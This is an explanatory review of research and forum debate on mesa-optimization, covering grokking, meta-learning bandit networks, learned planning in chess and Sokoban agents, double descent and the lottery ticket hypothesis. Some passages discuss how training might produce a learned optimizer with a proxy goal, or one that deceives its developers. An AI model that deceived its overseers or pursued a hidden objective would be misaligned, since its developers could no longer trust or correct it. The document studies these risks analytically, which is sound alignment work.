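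The OLMoE study's most useful result for safety may be a way of monitoring progress. In OLMoE, each token passes through only a few of the many small subnetworks in a layer. After the loss levelled off, the model increasingly sent related texts along similar routes, and this tracked its later test scores. Unlike Nanda's progress measures, this one doesn't require even a rough idea of which algorithm to look for. However, it tracks general performance, so it couldn't reveal a specific capability such as deception.

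*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) found a similar delay when models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters learned grammar. Accuracy on the training split generally rose before accuracy on the validation split. On most of the datasets, the smallest model reached 80% on the validation split before the largest did, contrary to orthonormal's claim that bigger models grok faster. This may be because all the models trained for the same number of steps, so the larger ones had less data per parameter.

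**Reinforcement learning.** *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest sudden gain. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, puzzles in a programming syntax they had invented. The model solved none of them in 128 attempts each. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help, because the model never earned a reward to learn from. So the researchers first rewarded it for passing individual test cases, and then only for complete solutions. After that switch, it solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 steps, then abruptly climbed to nearly 100%.

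This is a real example of a language model suddenly acquiring an ability it could not use before. But it isn't grokking in the original sense, because the model was failing on its training puzzles during the plateau and so had no memorised solutions for a general circuit to replace. In a separate set of programming tasks, Sun and colleagues found that trained models coped with harder versions and new combinations of familiar skills, but still struggled when a problem needed a qualitatively different approach.

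*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers an explanation for plateaus like this one. It proves that, in a simplified version of training on tasks of different lengths, a large gap in difficulty between tasks produces a long period of almost no reward and then a rapid rise. Until the model can reliably carry out a long task, most of its rewards come from lucky guesses, which teach it nothing useful. Meanwhile, it keeps improving on shorter tasks, and this eventually makes the long one possible.

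Steady progress can look abrupt. For example, if a task has 20 independent steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, it completes the whole task about 0.08% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. This qualifies Nanda's point about capabilities that need many circuits, which develop gradually if each circuit helps separately but can appear suddenly if the task needs all of them. Developers might still get a warning if they measured the individual steps.

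**Combining facts.** In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (ACL 2026), He, Zhang and colleagues examined what a network gains by grokking. (Kaiyu He is not the He who studied the frequencies in modular addition.) They trained transformers on 40,000 invented facts and on questions that combine two of them, such as "When was Barack's wife born?". For 2,000 of the facts, training included no combined questions. The transformers' layers share weights, which makes it easier to use the answer to one lookup as the input to the next.

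The networks fitted their training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, they began to identify the intermediate answer (Barack's wife, in the example) for the held-out facts. They needed over a million steps to answer the combined questions reliably. But when He and colleagues added training questions that used the held-out facts in both positions, the networks reached that point within 300,000 steps, and they also went through the intermediate answer. The researchers conclude that the networks learn this reasoning path early, from the ordinary facts, and that grokking slowly connects the remaining facts to it.

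This makes grokking look less like the sudden arrival of a new way of reasoning. The evidence for "identical" paths is somewhat coarse, though, because it depends on whether the researchers could read the intermediate answer from the middle layers, and two networks could pass that test but differ in other ways.

When the researchers added questions that used the held-out facts only in the second position, accuracy followed a typical grokking curve, but the networks didn't use the intermediate answer to reach the final one. They then failed to combine new facts with old ones. A sudden rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence about what a network has learned, and even weaker evidence about whether it contains an optimizer.

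Even the networks with the expected circuit had trouble with new facts. After learning 2,000 more, they could often use a new fact in the first step of a question, but not in the second, even when they had found the right intermediate answer. They needed either much more data or another long period of grokking. Their advantage was much narrower than the one orthonormal expected an optimizer to have, though these networks had been trained only on artificial facts.

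## Was a recurrent network that learns within an episode evidence of mesa-optimization?

The argument from grokking relied on an analogy between an addition circuit and a planner. Forum readers already had what looked like a better candidate for a mesa-optimizer, a recurrent network that kept learning after its weights were fixed and seemed to run its own learning algorithm. But this was very weak evidence of mesa-optimization as Hubinger and colleagues defined it, because a network can learn in this way without any internal search.

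### The experiments

In a bandit problem, a player chooses between slot machines, or "arms", that pay out with unknown probabilities. The player has to try the arms to find the best one, but pulling a worse arm earns less reward on average.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained a small recurrent network on 20,000 two-armed bandit problems. Each problem was one episode of 100 pulls, and they reset the network's memory between episodes. At each pull, the network received its previous action, the reward from that action and the pull number.

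They then froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new problems. It tried both arms and gradually settled on the better one. The best training runs lost less reward than two standard bandit algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, though more than the Gittins index, which is optimal for this kind of problem. When the researchers removed the reward from its input, the network did no better than chance.

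The network could also learn to accept a smaller immediate reward in exchange for information. In another experiment, one of eleven arms gave a reward of 5, nine gave 1, and the last gave between 0.1 and 1. The amount from this last arm showed which arm gave 5. Each episode lasted five pulls. The trained network pulled the informative arm first and then the best arm four times, which earns 20.55 on average. Trying the other arms one by one until the best is found earns 11 on average.

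Researchers at OpenAI and Berkeley published almost the same idea that month. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) let the network keep its memory over several episodes of the same task and cleared it when the task changed. The table gives the network's average total reward on bandit problems.

| Pulls | Arms | Random choice | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
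| 100 | 10 | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

On the hardest problem, RL² performed clearly worse than the Gittins index. When the researchers trained the same network to copy the index's choices, it matched the index's performance, so the shortfall came from the reinforcement learning rather than the network.

Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018), with Matt Botvinick and others at DeepMind, turned the idea into a theory of the brain. They proposed that the dopamine system slowly trains the prefrontal cortex, which then learns quickly through its own activity. In one of their simulations, the network, like people, learned faster when payout probabilities were changing quickly. The learning inside the network differed a lot from the learning that produced it, since its learning rate within an episode was thousands of times the 0.00005 that the researchers had used to adjust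 its weights.

### Why a good policy has to remember rewards

Suppose one arm gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and a coin toss decides which is which for each episode. A policy that ignores past rewards gets a reward half the time on average, whatever order it pulls the arms in.

A policy that remembers one reward does much better. If it pulls arm A and wins, the chance that A is the good arm rises from 50% to 90%. Pulling A again then pays off with probability

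$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82.$$

If A loses, switching to B also wins with probability 0.82. The expected reward over two pulls is 1.32, compared with 1 for any policy that ignores rewards.

The best policy for the whole episode needs to store only one number. This is a tally that starts at zero, goes up by 1 for each win on A or loss on B, and goes down by 1 for each loss on A or win on B. If the tally is $d$, the odds that A is the good arm are $9^d$ to 1.

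| Tally | Chance that A is the good arm | Chance that A pays on the next pull |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 90% | 82% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 89% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 90% |

The player should pull A when the tally is positive and B when it is negative. Exploring has no extra value here, because pulling A reveals as much about both arms as pulling B does. This rule only adds, subtracts and checks a sign, but someone watching from the outside would see it try the arms, learn from the results and settle on the better one.

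A planner could make exactly the same choices by listing both possibilities for which arm is good, working out their probabilities, calculating the expected reward from each arm and picking the arm with the higher one. Of the two, only the planner fits the definition of an optimizer in "Risks from Learned Optimization", but nobody could distinguish it from the tally by their choices on these problems.

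### Scholl's post

Adam Scholl's 2020 forum post summarised the 2018 paper and an interview with Botvinick. Botvinick said that his group had not set out to build a system that learns to learn, and that the network's own learning algorithm emerged "out of thin air". The group concluded that this happens whenever a system has memory, reinforcement learning adjusts its weights, and its tasks are related.

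Scholl called the result a relatively clear example of mesa-optimization and took it as tentative evidence that training strongly tends to produce mesa-optimizers. Scholl also noted that if the brain works like this, people contain one learning system trained by another, yet the two don't regularly come into catastrophic conflict. Scholl wondered whether the brain has some protection that alignment researchers could learn from.

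Daniel Kokotajlo commented that learning with frozen weights was "crazy" and a big deal, because it suggested that mesa-optimization was likely and hard to avoid. By the time Rohin Shah objected, the curated post had more karma than any other on the Alignment Forum. Another commenter thought its lead over four other posts was basically noise, because votes had gained weight over time.

### Shah's objection

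Shah argued that the result followed from what people already knew about reinforcement learning:

1. The best policy for these bandit problems has to keep track of past rewards and act on them.
2. Reinforcement learning tends to find policies that are close to the best.
3. So a network trained on these problems should learn to act on past rewards, and nobody should be surprised when it does.
4. So nobody should change their mind about mesa-optimization because of it.

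The tally supports the first step. Duan and colleagues had made much the same argument in 2016, before presenting any results. They reasoned that the right strategy depends on which task the agent faces, so training leaves it ["forced to integrate all the information it has received"](#). The effect also predates deep reinforcement learning. As Wang and colleagues acknowledged, Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues had shown in 2001 that a recurrent network can keep learning with fixed weights when it receives the correct answers instead of rewards.

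The second step is less secure. In one of the 2016 experiments, an agent had to find out which of two unfamiliar images earned a reward, and only 43% of training runs reached top performance, even with the better of two network designs. A successful result is therefore not guaranteed, but this doesn't strengthen the case for mesa-optimization, because unreliable training lowers both the numerator and the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

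Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance to the hypothesis that networks trained in this way usually search internally. If the result was 95% likely under that hypothesis and 90% likely otherwise, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06 and the chance rises to 10.5%. If only half of all training runs succeed, both likelihoods halve and the chance still rises to 10.5%.

Another reader might also start at 10% but think that a network without internal search had only a 10% chance of learning with frozen weights. The ratio is then 9.5, and that reader's initial 10% rises to 51%. The two readers disagree only about what a network can do without search, and the tally shows that the second reader's estimate is far too low. Kokotajlo made a similar correction after reading Shah's comment, and suggested that the result was evidence only for people who hadn't understood the theory well enough to predict it.

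### Scholl's replies

Scholl replied that the researchers had been surprised. Several had computer science degrees, and all but one had co-authored earlier machine learning papers, so they presumably knew basic reinforcement learning theory. Shah accepted this as evidence against his claim that the result would be obvious to specialists, and said he couldn't explain their surprise. He suggested the result might have been more surprising to neuroscientists, the intended readers of the 2018 paper.

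The 2016 paper makes the result look less accidental than the interview does. Wang and colleagues present their method as an extension of Hochreiter's and say they expected rapid learning in the experiment with images. They use the word "surprising" for a narrower finding, that a simple training method had produced behaviour that looked like planning.

Scholl also pointed out that OpenAI's researchers had described their agent as a learning algorithm in its own right. Shah did not object to that description, only to readers treating the result as strong new evidence.

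Scholl's best evidence for internal search was an experiment designed to distinguish planning from simpler learning. (Scholl credited it to OpenAI, but it comes from the 2016 DeepMind paper.) The agent chooses between two actions. The first leads to room X 75% of the time and room Y 25% of the time, and the second does the reverse. In any given episode, one room gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%.

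Suppose the agent takes the second action, happens to end up in X, and gets a reward. An agent that just repeats rewarded actions will take the second action again, but a planner will switch to the first, because the first leads to X more often. The network also switched to the first action.

But the agent can also do this by keeping a running tally of which room seems to be giving reward and following the fixed rule "if X is ahead, take the first action". The links between actions and rooms were the same in every episode, so training could build this rule into the weights, and the network would never have to predict where an action leads.

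Wang and colleagues suspected that their network worked something like this. They noted that a system without planning can produce the same pattern if it represents the situation suitably. They also cited earlier work in which recurrent networks trained on random mazes came closer to real planning, so they left open whether more varied tasks would produce real planning.

In 2018, Wang and Kurth-Nelson ran a finer analysis of how rewards from several trials back affected the network's choices. The choices resembled a pattern in rats that rules out one alternative to planning. This is better evidence than the original test, but it doesn't exclude the running count. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, a 2024 study of animals on a similar task, supports an explanation like the running count. Rewards made the animals favour the action that usually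 led to the rewarded state, apparently because the animals had inferred something hidden about the task.

Scholl found it hard to imagine how OpenAI's agent could find targets in unfamiliar mazes without doing something that people could reasonably call searching. The agent does search by moving around the maze until it finds the target, and it returns there more directly in the next episode. Internal search would mean comparing possible routes before moving. An agent with a good exploration habit and a memory for places could behave this way without comparing routes first.

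"Risks from Learned Optimization" had already discussed the two 2016 papers and described this kind of research as seeming "the closest to producing mesa-optimizers". Hubinger still agreed with Shah that the result was no new evidence, which confused Scholl. The two positions are compatible, because the 2016 results were already part of the case in 2019, and "closest" doesn't mean that they met the definition.

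Still, Scholl had some reason to be confused. A footnote in the same paper cites Duan and colleagues as showing that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms, a stronger claim than the main text makes. Elsewhere, Hubinger and colleagues write that it would be hard to tell whether a given model is a mesa-optimizer, because interpretability is limited and "optimizer" has no precise general definition.

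Scholl's last argument was about the brain and didn't depend on what the small network was doing. If the prefrontal cortex is a larger version of that network, and people use it to search through plans, then larger artificial networks might come to search as well. The argument is reasonable but indirect. It holds only if the 2018 theory is right about the brain and scale is the main difference between the brain and these networks.

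### What people meant by mesa-optimization

Much of the argument came from people using one word for different things. Shah said he had first read "search" in the 2019 paper as just an example of learning in general, but found that most people thought mesa-optimization depended on which algorithm the weights encode. Studying behaviour can't establish which algorithm that is.

Scholl joked about becoming a "search panpsychist", someone who sees search everywhere. Shah replied that on such a broad view, any generally intelligent system trained by reinforcement learning is a mesa-optimizer by definition, since it must be able to learn quickly. The probability that such a system is a mesa-optimizer is then close to 1 before any experiment, so no result can raise it much.

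Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, separated several possibilities in a follow-up post. The table applies them to the bandit network.

| What the network might be doing | Does its behaviour show this? |
|---|---|
| Searching through options for one that scores well | No, because a tally could make the same choices |
| Steering towards a result without comparing options, like a thermostat | Yes, in a loose sense |
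| Working out which familiar kind of task it faces | Yes |
| Using a general method to learn quite unfamiliar tasks | Only slightly, because its test tasks resembled its training tasks |

Demski pointed out that the boundary between ordinary prediction and a learned learning algorithm is fuzzy. A system that predicts the weather might learn that rain tends to follow rain. If the patterns keep changing, it also has to learn which pattern currently holds, and at some point its predictions start to look like those of a general learning algorithm. GPT-3 also picked up tasks from examples with its weights fixed, but forum readers had found this much less alarming than the same ability in a reinforcement learning agent. Demski saw no good reason for the difference.

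Demski first thought the result was significant evidence for mesa-optimization, but later decided it was only a small amount. Thinking about it still made Demski expect more inner alignment problems, because a system that learns as it goes is less constrained by its training. That concern doesn't require internal search. Hubinger and colleagues only assumed that search makes a system's goals coherent, and weren't sure it was necessary or sufficient for that.

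The 2019 paper's main argument for expecting mesa-optimizers also covers more than search. It treats training as having a fixed amount of optimization, $P$, to spend on $N$ situations that each need a different policy. The network can do an amount $x$ of the work itself in each situation, which costs $f(x)$ to train. Training then favours the $x$ that maximises

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Suppose that $P = 100$ and $f(x) = x^2$. The best $x$ is 0.5 with one situation, 5 with ten, and 10 with twenty or more, since $P$ does not allow a larger value. Varied tasks, such as a long series of random bandit problems, therefore favour networks that do more of the work themselves. But the paper measures this work by how far it narrows down the options, and a tally that identifies the better of two arms also narrows them down. The formula therefore gives a reason to expect learning within an episode,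 but it does not imply that this learning will take the form of search.

The bandit experiments give even less evidence of a separate goal. Wang and colleagues found that networks trained on linked arms, where one is good exactly when the other is bad, did worse on independent arms. The tally would have the same problem. If the arms gave rewards 20% and 10% of the time, it would count each loss on one arm as a point for the other and keep switching. This is a real failure to generalise, but it comes from a wrong assumption about the arms rather than a different objective.

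### What researchers found inside networks

The 2018 paper did examine the bandit network's activations and found that some units encoded the last action, the last reward and the current value of the choices, while about 37% tracked how quickly the payout probabilities were changing. A good running summary would contain these quantities, but finding them doesn't show how the network turns the summary into a choice.

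If training succeeds completely, the network should behave like the Bayes-optimal policy, which makes the best use of the evidence given how often each kind of problem occurs. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes RL² in these terms. In 2020, Vladimir Mikulik, a co-author of "Risks from Learned Optimization", and colleagues compared the internal states of such networks with those of Bayes-optimal agents and found a similar computational structure. *Meta-learned models of cognition*, whose authors include Botvinick and Wang, builds on this result. The 2020 finding makes the running summary the more likely explanation of the bandit network, because a Bayes-optimal agent for these problems can work from counts of wins and losses.

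In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), Johannes von Oswald and colleagues made the most explicit claim to have found mesa-optimizers. They gave small transformers a few pairs of numbers $(x_i, y_i)$ related by a linear rule, followed by a new $x$, and trained them to predict the matching $y$.

One step of gradient descent on the $N$ example pairs, starting from a weight of zero and with step size $\eta$, gives the prediction

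$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x).$$

A simplified attention layer can compute this directly by comparing the new $x$ with each $x_i$ and summing the $y_i$, weighted by the match. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), with $\eta = 0.4$, the formula predicts 6 for $x = 3$, which is correct if the rule is to double $x$. Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained transformers made predictions very similar to those of gradient descent, and that in some cases the trained weights matched the construction.

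This is much stronger evidence than the bandit behaviour, because it identifies the algorithm in the weights. Gradient descent is also one of Hubinger and colleagues' examples of optimization. However, a single step from zero amounts to evaluating a formula, and the layer never compares candidate answers. The case for mesa-optimization is stronger when several layers carry out several steps. Even then, the network is only reducing its error on the examples in its input, which is very different from having plans about the world.

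"Risks from Learned Optimization" predicted that a network trained by ordinary reinforcement learning to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search, which tries out moves and replies several turns ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues tested a related case: the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, without the hand-written search that normally accompanies it.

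In some positions, the network's choice of move depended heavily on its activations for squares that would matter only later in the game. Some attention heads carried information from the squares of future moves to the squares of earlier ones. In positions where the network rated a single line of play as best, a simple probe could read the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

The network represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one, which tallying rewards in a bandit task never involves. This is evidence of look-ahead more than of a full tree search, which would compare several lines instead of following one good one. It also only partly supports the 2019 prediction, because Leela's developers trained the network on the results of a hand-written tree search, so it learned to look ahead by imitating a system that already did.

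The closest match to what Scholl had in mind is *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Thomas Bush and colleagues. They studied a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one stuck. The network had no built-in planner and learned to play through reinforcement learning.

Bush and colleagues used linear probes on the agent's activations to predict where it would later move and push boxes. They saw plans form before the agent acted, and when they edited a plan, its behaviour changed to match. The plans appeared at about the same point in training as the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time. The planning process closely resembled a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets in parallel.

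This is good evidence that a recurrent network trained only by reinforcement learning can learn to plan internally, as Scholl expected. It doesn't strengthen the bandit result, because planning helps in Sokoban in a way it doesn't with two slot machines, and because the Sokoban evidence came from the network's activations. It is also of little use for judging inner alignment, because the researchers found plans for solving the puzzles the agent was trained on, and a network can search for such plans without having a goal that conflicts with its training.

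## What did forum writers add to double descent and the lottery ticket hypothesis?

Forum writers used double descent to make an argument about alignment and turned the lottery ticket hypothesis into a bolder, more testable claim, but they didn't run experiments on either. Evan Hubinger, lead author on "Risks from Learned Optimization", argued that double descent shows how strongly training favors simple solutions, which might include mesa-optimizers. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, restated the lottery ticket hypothesis so that it was no longer about subnetworks.

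### Why the error peaks

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), Belkin, Hsu and colleagues fitted models to 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The models computed random features from each image, and training adjusted only the weights on those features. As the number of features grew, test error fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 features, where the model was useless for classifying new digits. With more features the error fell again, below the best result from a small model.

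At the peak, a model has just enough weights to fit the data, so there is only one way to fit it, noise included. A larger model can fit the same data in many ways. In linear models like these, gradient descent starting from zero converges to the solution with the smallest weights.

A tiny example shows the whole curve. Suppose that a quantity equals $a + b$, and that someone measures it twice with some error:

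- In the first measurement, $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so the true value is 1, but the reading is 1.5.
- In the second, $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$, so the true value is 2.5, but the reading is 2.

A third feature, $c$, is irrelevant, and happens to be 1 in the first measurement and −1 in the second.

| Features used | Best weights | Norm of weights | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 2.00 |
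| $a$ | 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| $a$, $b$ | 1.5, −2 | 2.50 | 9.25 |
| $a$, $b$, $c$ | 1.14, 0.13, 0.36 | 1.21 | 0.90 |

(The last column is the average squared error if the features of new data vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1, ignoring measurement noise.)

With two weights and two measurements, the model must give $b$ a weight of −2 to fit the readings, although the true weight is 1. The third feature lets it absorb the errors with much smaller weights. An extra feature can never raise the smallest possible norm at this stage, because the old solution still fits if the new feature gets a weight of zero. But a smaller norm doesn't guarantee a good prediction. If $c$ were 1 in both measurements, the error would be about 2.4, which is much lower than 9.25 but higher than the error from using $a$ alone.

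Belkin and colleagues saw the same effect when they fitted curves to ten points. The norm was about 695 with 40 features and 159 with 4,000, and the 4,000-feature curve was visibly smoother.

For deep networks, the number of weights is a poor guide to where the peak will be. Nakkiran and colleagues replaced it with "effective model complexity", the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly:

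$$\text{EMC} = \max\{n : \text{average training error on } n \text{ examples} \le \varepsilon\}.$$

"Deep Double Descent" proposes that test error peaks when a network's effective model complexity (EMC), the largest number of examples its training procedure can fit with almost no error, is close to the size of the actual training set. Longer training raises the EMC, so a single large network can pass through the peak as it trains. More data can also move a network back towards the peak. In one translation experiment, some transformers performed worse with 4.5 times as much data.

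The hypothesis passes the intervention test fairly well, since changes that made the training data harder to fit, such as adding wrong labels, moved the peak towards larger models. But it is imprecise, because Nakkiran and colleagues chose $\varepsilon = 0.1$ by rule of thumb and couldn't say how wide the bad region would be. The peak was clearest when they deliberately mislabelled some of the training examples, and it often disappeared when they stopped training at the best moment.

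Double descent doesn't require a neural network. *Double Descent Demystified* shows the spike in test error in ordinary linear regression on three real datasets, including life expectancy and California house prices.

### Hubinger's argument

Hubinger posted *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"* the day Nakkiran and colleagues released their paper. Most of the post summarises their results and those of Belkin and colleagues. Hubinger explained the peak in test error in terms of inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. In his account, stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which estimates each step from a random batch of examples) has almost no alternative solutions available at the peak, so its inductive bias has more influence past the peak, where there are many.

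He then concluded that if those preferences favour simplicity, they might favour mesa-optimizers, because an optimizer is a compact way to represent a complicated policy. They might also favour a simple proxy over the intended objective, and possibly a system that deceives its developers.

Rohin Shah asked Hubinger why double descent mattered so much for this, and Hubinger replied two weeks later in *Inductive biases stick around* (2019). A common argument about Bayesian learning held that evidence swamps the prior as data accumulates, and some people had concluded that a preference for simplicity would stop mattering as machine learning scaled up. Hubinger answered that past the double descent peak, every model fits the training data perfectly, so any further improvement must come from the implicit prior. In that sense, he wrote, "larger models can actually be simpler than smaller models".

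Belkin and colleagues had already made the point about simplicity. They called choosing the smoothest function that fits the data "a form of Occam's razor" and wrote that larger models make simpler solutions available. Hubinger quoted this passage in his first post. His account of double descent mostly restates theirs, but he added the step from simplicity to mesa-optimization.

### The objections

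The commenter samsamoa pointed out that developers normally stop training early, which removes the peak. Hubinger agreed, but thought double descent still showed why bigger models are better. The commenter objected to the idea of a sharp change between regimes, and expected size and inductive bias to both help smoothly over the whole range.

Shah doubted that the effect was common enough to support such a counterintuitive conclusion. He also expected powerful AI systems to have far too much data to fit perfectly, so they would never pass the peak. Belkin and colleagues had made a similar point about ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled photographs in a thousand categories. A network might need around a billion weights to fit it perfectly, more than many ImageNet networks had. Shah added that the case for mesa-optimization shouldn't depend on passing the peak, since people are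 mesa-optimizers and don't fit all their data either.

This objection is a strong argument against using double descent as evidence, but it doesn't show that inductive biases are unimportant. Hubinger had said that they also matter before the peak, especially when training is short.

John Maxwell's objection is the most damaging to the alignment argument. He pointed out that people use "simple" to mean both "smooth" and "having a short description", which are different properties. Penalising large weights makes a function smoother without shortening its description, while rounding the weights shortens the description without making the function smoother. The argument for mesa-optimizers is about short descriptions, but the theory of double descent was mainly about small norms. Even if SGD finds compressible functions and mesa-optimizers are compressible, the functions SGD finds might not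 be mesa-optimizers.

A commenter on a blog post by Nakkiran and colleagues had found a related problem. The post illustrated double descent by fitting a polynomial of degree 1,000 to noisy points from a cubic curve, which worked surprisingly well. The commenter noticed that their scaling of the terms favored low-degree ones. With a different scaling, the high-degree polynomial badly overfitted. Nakkiran and colleagues agreed that the scaling mattered, but replied that the new curve was still mostly smooth with narrow spikes, and had a much lower test error than the curve at the double descent peak. Which solution counts as simplest therefore depends partly on how someone sets up the model.

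The experiments also provide no direct evidence about objectives, because Nakkiran and colleagues trained image classifiers and translation models and measured their errors. A preference for simple classifiers is compatible with many views about which goals an agent would learn.

### Did he make a prediction?

Hubinger suspected that larger models would have lower Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces something) if one could ignore the noise in their weights and count only the "essential complexity". He gave no way to measure this, so readers of his post could not tell whether a particular result refuted his guess.

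Later research supports the guess in a looser form. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Andrew Gordon Wilson reports that larger networks can take less memory to store after training than smaller ones, if one compresses them. He also cites evidence that larger language models prefer to generate sequences with lower Kolmogorov complexity. Wilson connects compression to test error with a bound that holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

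$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{K \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $K$ is the model's complexity in bits and $n$ is the number of training examples. Suppose two models fit 50,000 examples perfectly, and one compresses to 10,000 bits and the other to 2,500. With 95% confidence, the bound limits their test errors to about 26% and 13%. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula, so a huge model can have a better guarantee than a small one.

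This addresses part of Maxwell's objection, because it is evidence about description length as well as smoothness. But Wilson disagrees with Hubinger about the role of SGD. He cites experiments in which researchers picked weights at random until they fit the training data, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained with SGD. He thinks this is because simple solutions take up more of the space of possible weights as a network grows, so almost any method that fits the data is likely to find one. Hubinger had mostly credited SGD, although he said in a footnote that the network's architecture also contributes.

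Other recent work supports Shah's doubts about how much the peak matters in practice. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) note that double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size, and they think the usual regularisation, including early stopping, may be why. Double descent is still easy to produce on purpose. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports it in networks that learned modular arithmetic from data with some wrong labels, across several optimisers and types of neuron. Bigger networks did better past the peak, though accuracy levelled off with some types of neuron.

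This research draws little on the forum posts. Wilson relies on decades-old statistical theory and doesn't discuss Hubinger's argument. Jeffares and van der Schaar quote Quintin Pope's forum roundup when they discuss grokking, but use only academic sources on double descent. Among academic papers, *You Are What You Eat* (2025) comes closest to Hubinger's conclusion. It uses singular learning theory to argue that a bias towards simplicity could give AI systems simplistic and dangerous substitutes for human values.

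### The lottery ticket experiment

In his first post, Hubinger also speculated that lottery tickets might explain double descent. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, had studied why pruning works. Researchers could often remove more than 90% of a trained network's weights without losing accuracy, but the smaller network did worse if they trained it from scratch.

Frankle and Carbin trained a network, permanently set its smallest weights to zero, reset the surviving weights to their initial random values, and trained the smaller network again. They repeated this in rounds. If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, about 21% are left after seven rounds, since $0.8^7 \approx 0.21$.

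The results for a network with 266,000 weights, trained on handwritten digits, were:

| Weights remaining | Result compared with the full network |
|---|---|
| 21% | Reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner |
| 13.5% | Over 0.3 percentage points more accurate |
| 3.6% | About the same speed and accuracy |

(Validation loss is the loss on held-out examples that researchers use to decide when to stop.)

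Both the pattern of connections and the starting weights mattered. When Frankle and Carbin gave the 21% network new random weights, it took 2.5 times as long to reach its lowest validation loss and was half a percentage point less accurate. They called the successful subnetworks "winning tickets". On harder image tasks, winning tickets learned up to 3.5 times faster than the full networks and were up to 3.5 percentage points more accurate.

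The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large random network contains a much smaller subnetwork that can match its accuracy in no more training steps, if trained alone from the same starting values. "The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" also proposes a conjecture, which it describes as untested, that SGD finds and trains a well-initialised subset of the weights. This would help explain why large networks are easy to train, because they contain more candidate subnetworks.

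The forum version often claimed more than either. According to LessWrong's page on the *Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, some subnetworks already approximate the final policy before training, and training mainly gives them more weight. But Frankle and Carbin's tickets were good at learning the task, which is different from already being able to do it. Researchers at Uber later did find untrained subnetworks that beat chance at recognizing handwritten digits. These subnetworks had an error rate of about 20%, compared with 90% for guessing, but even a simple linear classifier gets about 12%.

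Hubinger suggested, in what he called speculation, that a network at the double descent peak has to use all its weights to fit the data, while a larger one can rely on its winning tickets. If so, networks past the peak should be easier to prune than networks at the peak. Researchers could test this, though Hubinger didn't propose doing so.

The original hypothesis has held up reasonably well, with one important change. According to MIT CSAIL's project page, *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, small networks contain winning tickets at the start, but larger ones contain them only from early in training. Jeffares and van der Schaar think the hypothesis has strong evidence behind it but has not led to a practical way to find tickets before training. They quote Frankle saying in 2023 that he no longer thought people should research lottery tickets, although he still saw scientific lessons in the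 paper. Their discussion of lottery tickets doesn't mention the forum versions.

### Wentworth's version

In *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth started from research suggesting that the weights of very large networks change only slightly during training. If so, a linear approximation should describe the trained network well:

$$f(x, \theta_0 + \Delta\theta) \approx f(x, \theta_0) + \Delta\theta \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x, \theta_0).$$

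Here $\theta_0$ is the list of initial weights, $\Delta\theta$ is how much training changes them, and $\nabla_\theta f$ measures how the output responds to a small change in each weight. Each choice of $\Delta\theta$ gives a different function, and these functions together make up the "tangent space". In Wentworth's version, these functions are the tickets, and training picks one of them.

A model with one weight, $f(x) = \sin(\theta x)$, shows what this allows. If $\theta$ starts at 1, the approximation is

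$$\sin(x) + \Delta\theta \cdot x\cos(x).$$

At $x = 1$, moving $\theta$ to 1.1 gives 0.891, close to the approximation's 0.896. Moving $\theta$ to 2 gives 0.909, but the approximation gives 1.382, which is above the sine's maximum of 1. If training requires the larger change, the tangent space doesn't contain the function that training finds.

In Wentworth's version, the gradients $\nabla_\theta f(x, \theta_0)$ act as a fixed set of features, and training only chooses how to combine them. This rules out any training that substantially changes the features a network computes, whereas a winning ticket in Frankle and Carbin's hypothesis can learn entirely new ones. Wentworth's version also drops their claim about size. A ticket can involve every weight in the network, so pruning experiments can't test his version. He acknowledged that it was a large departure from the original.

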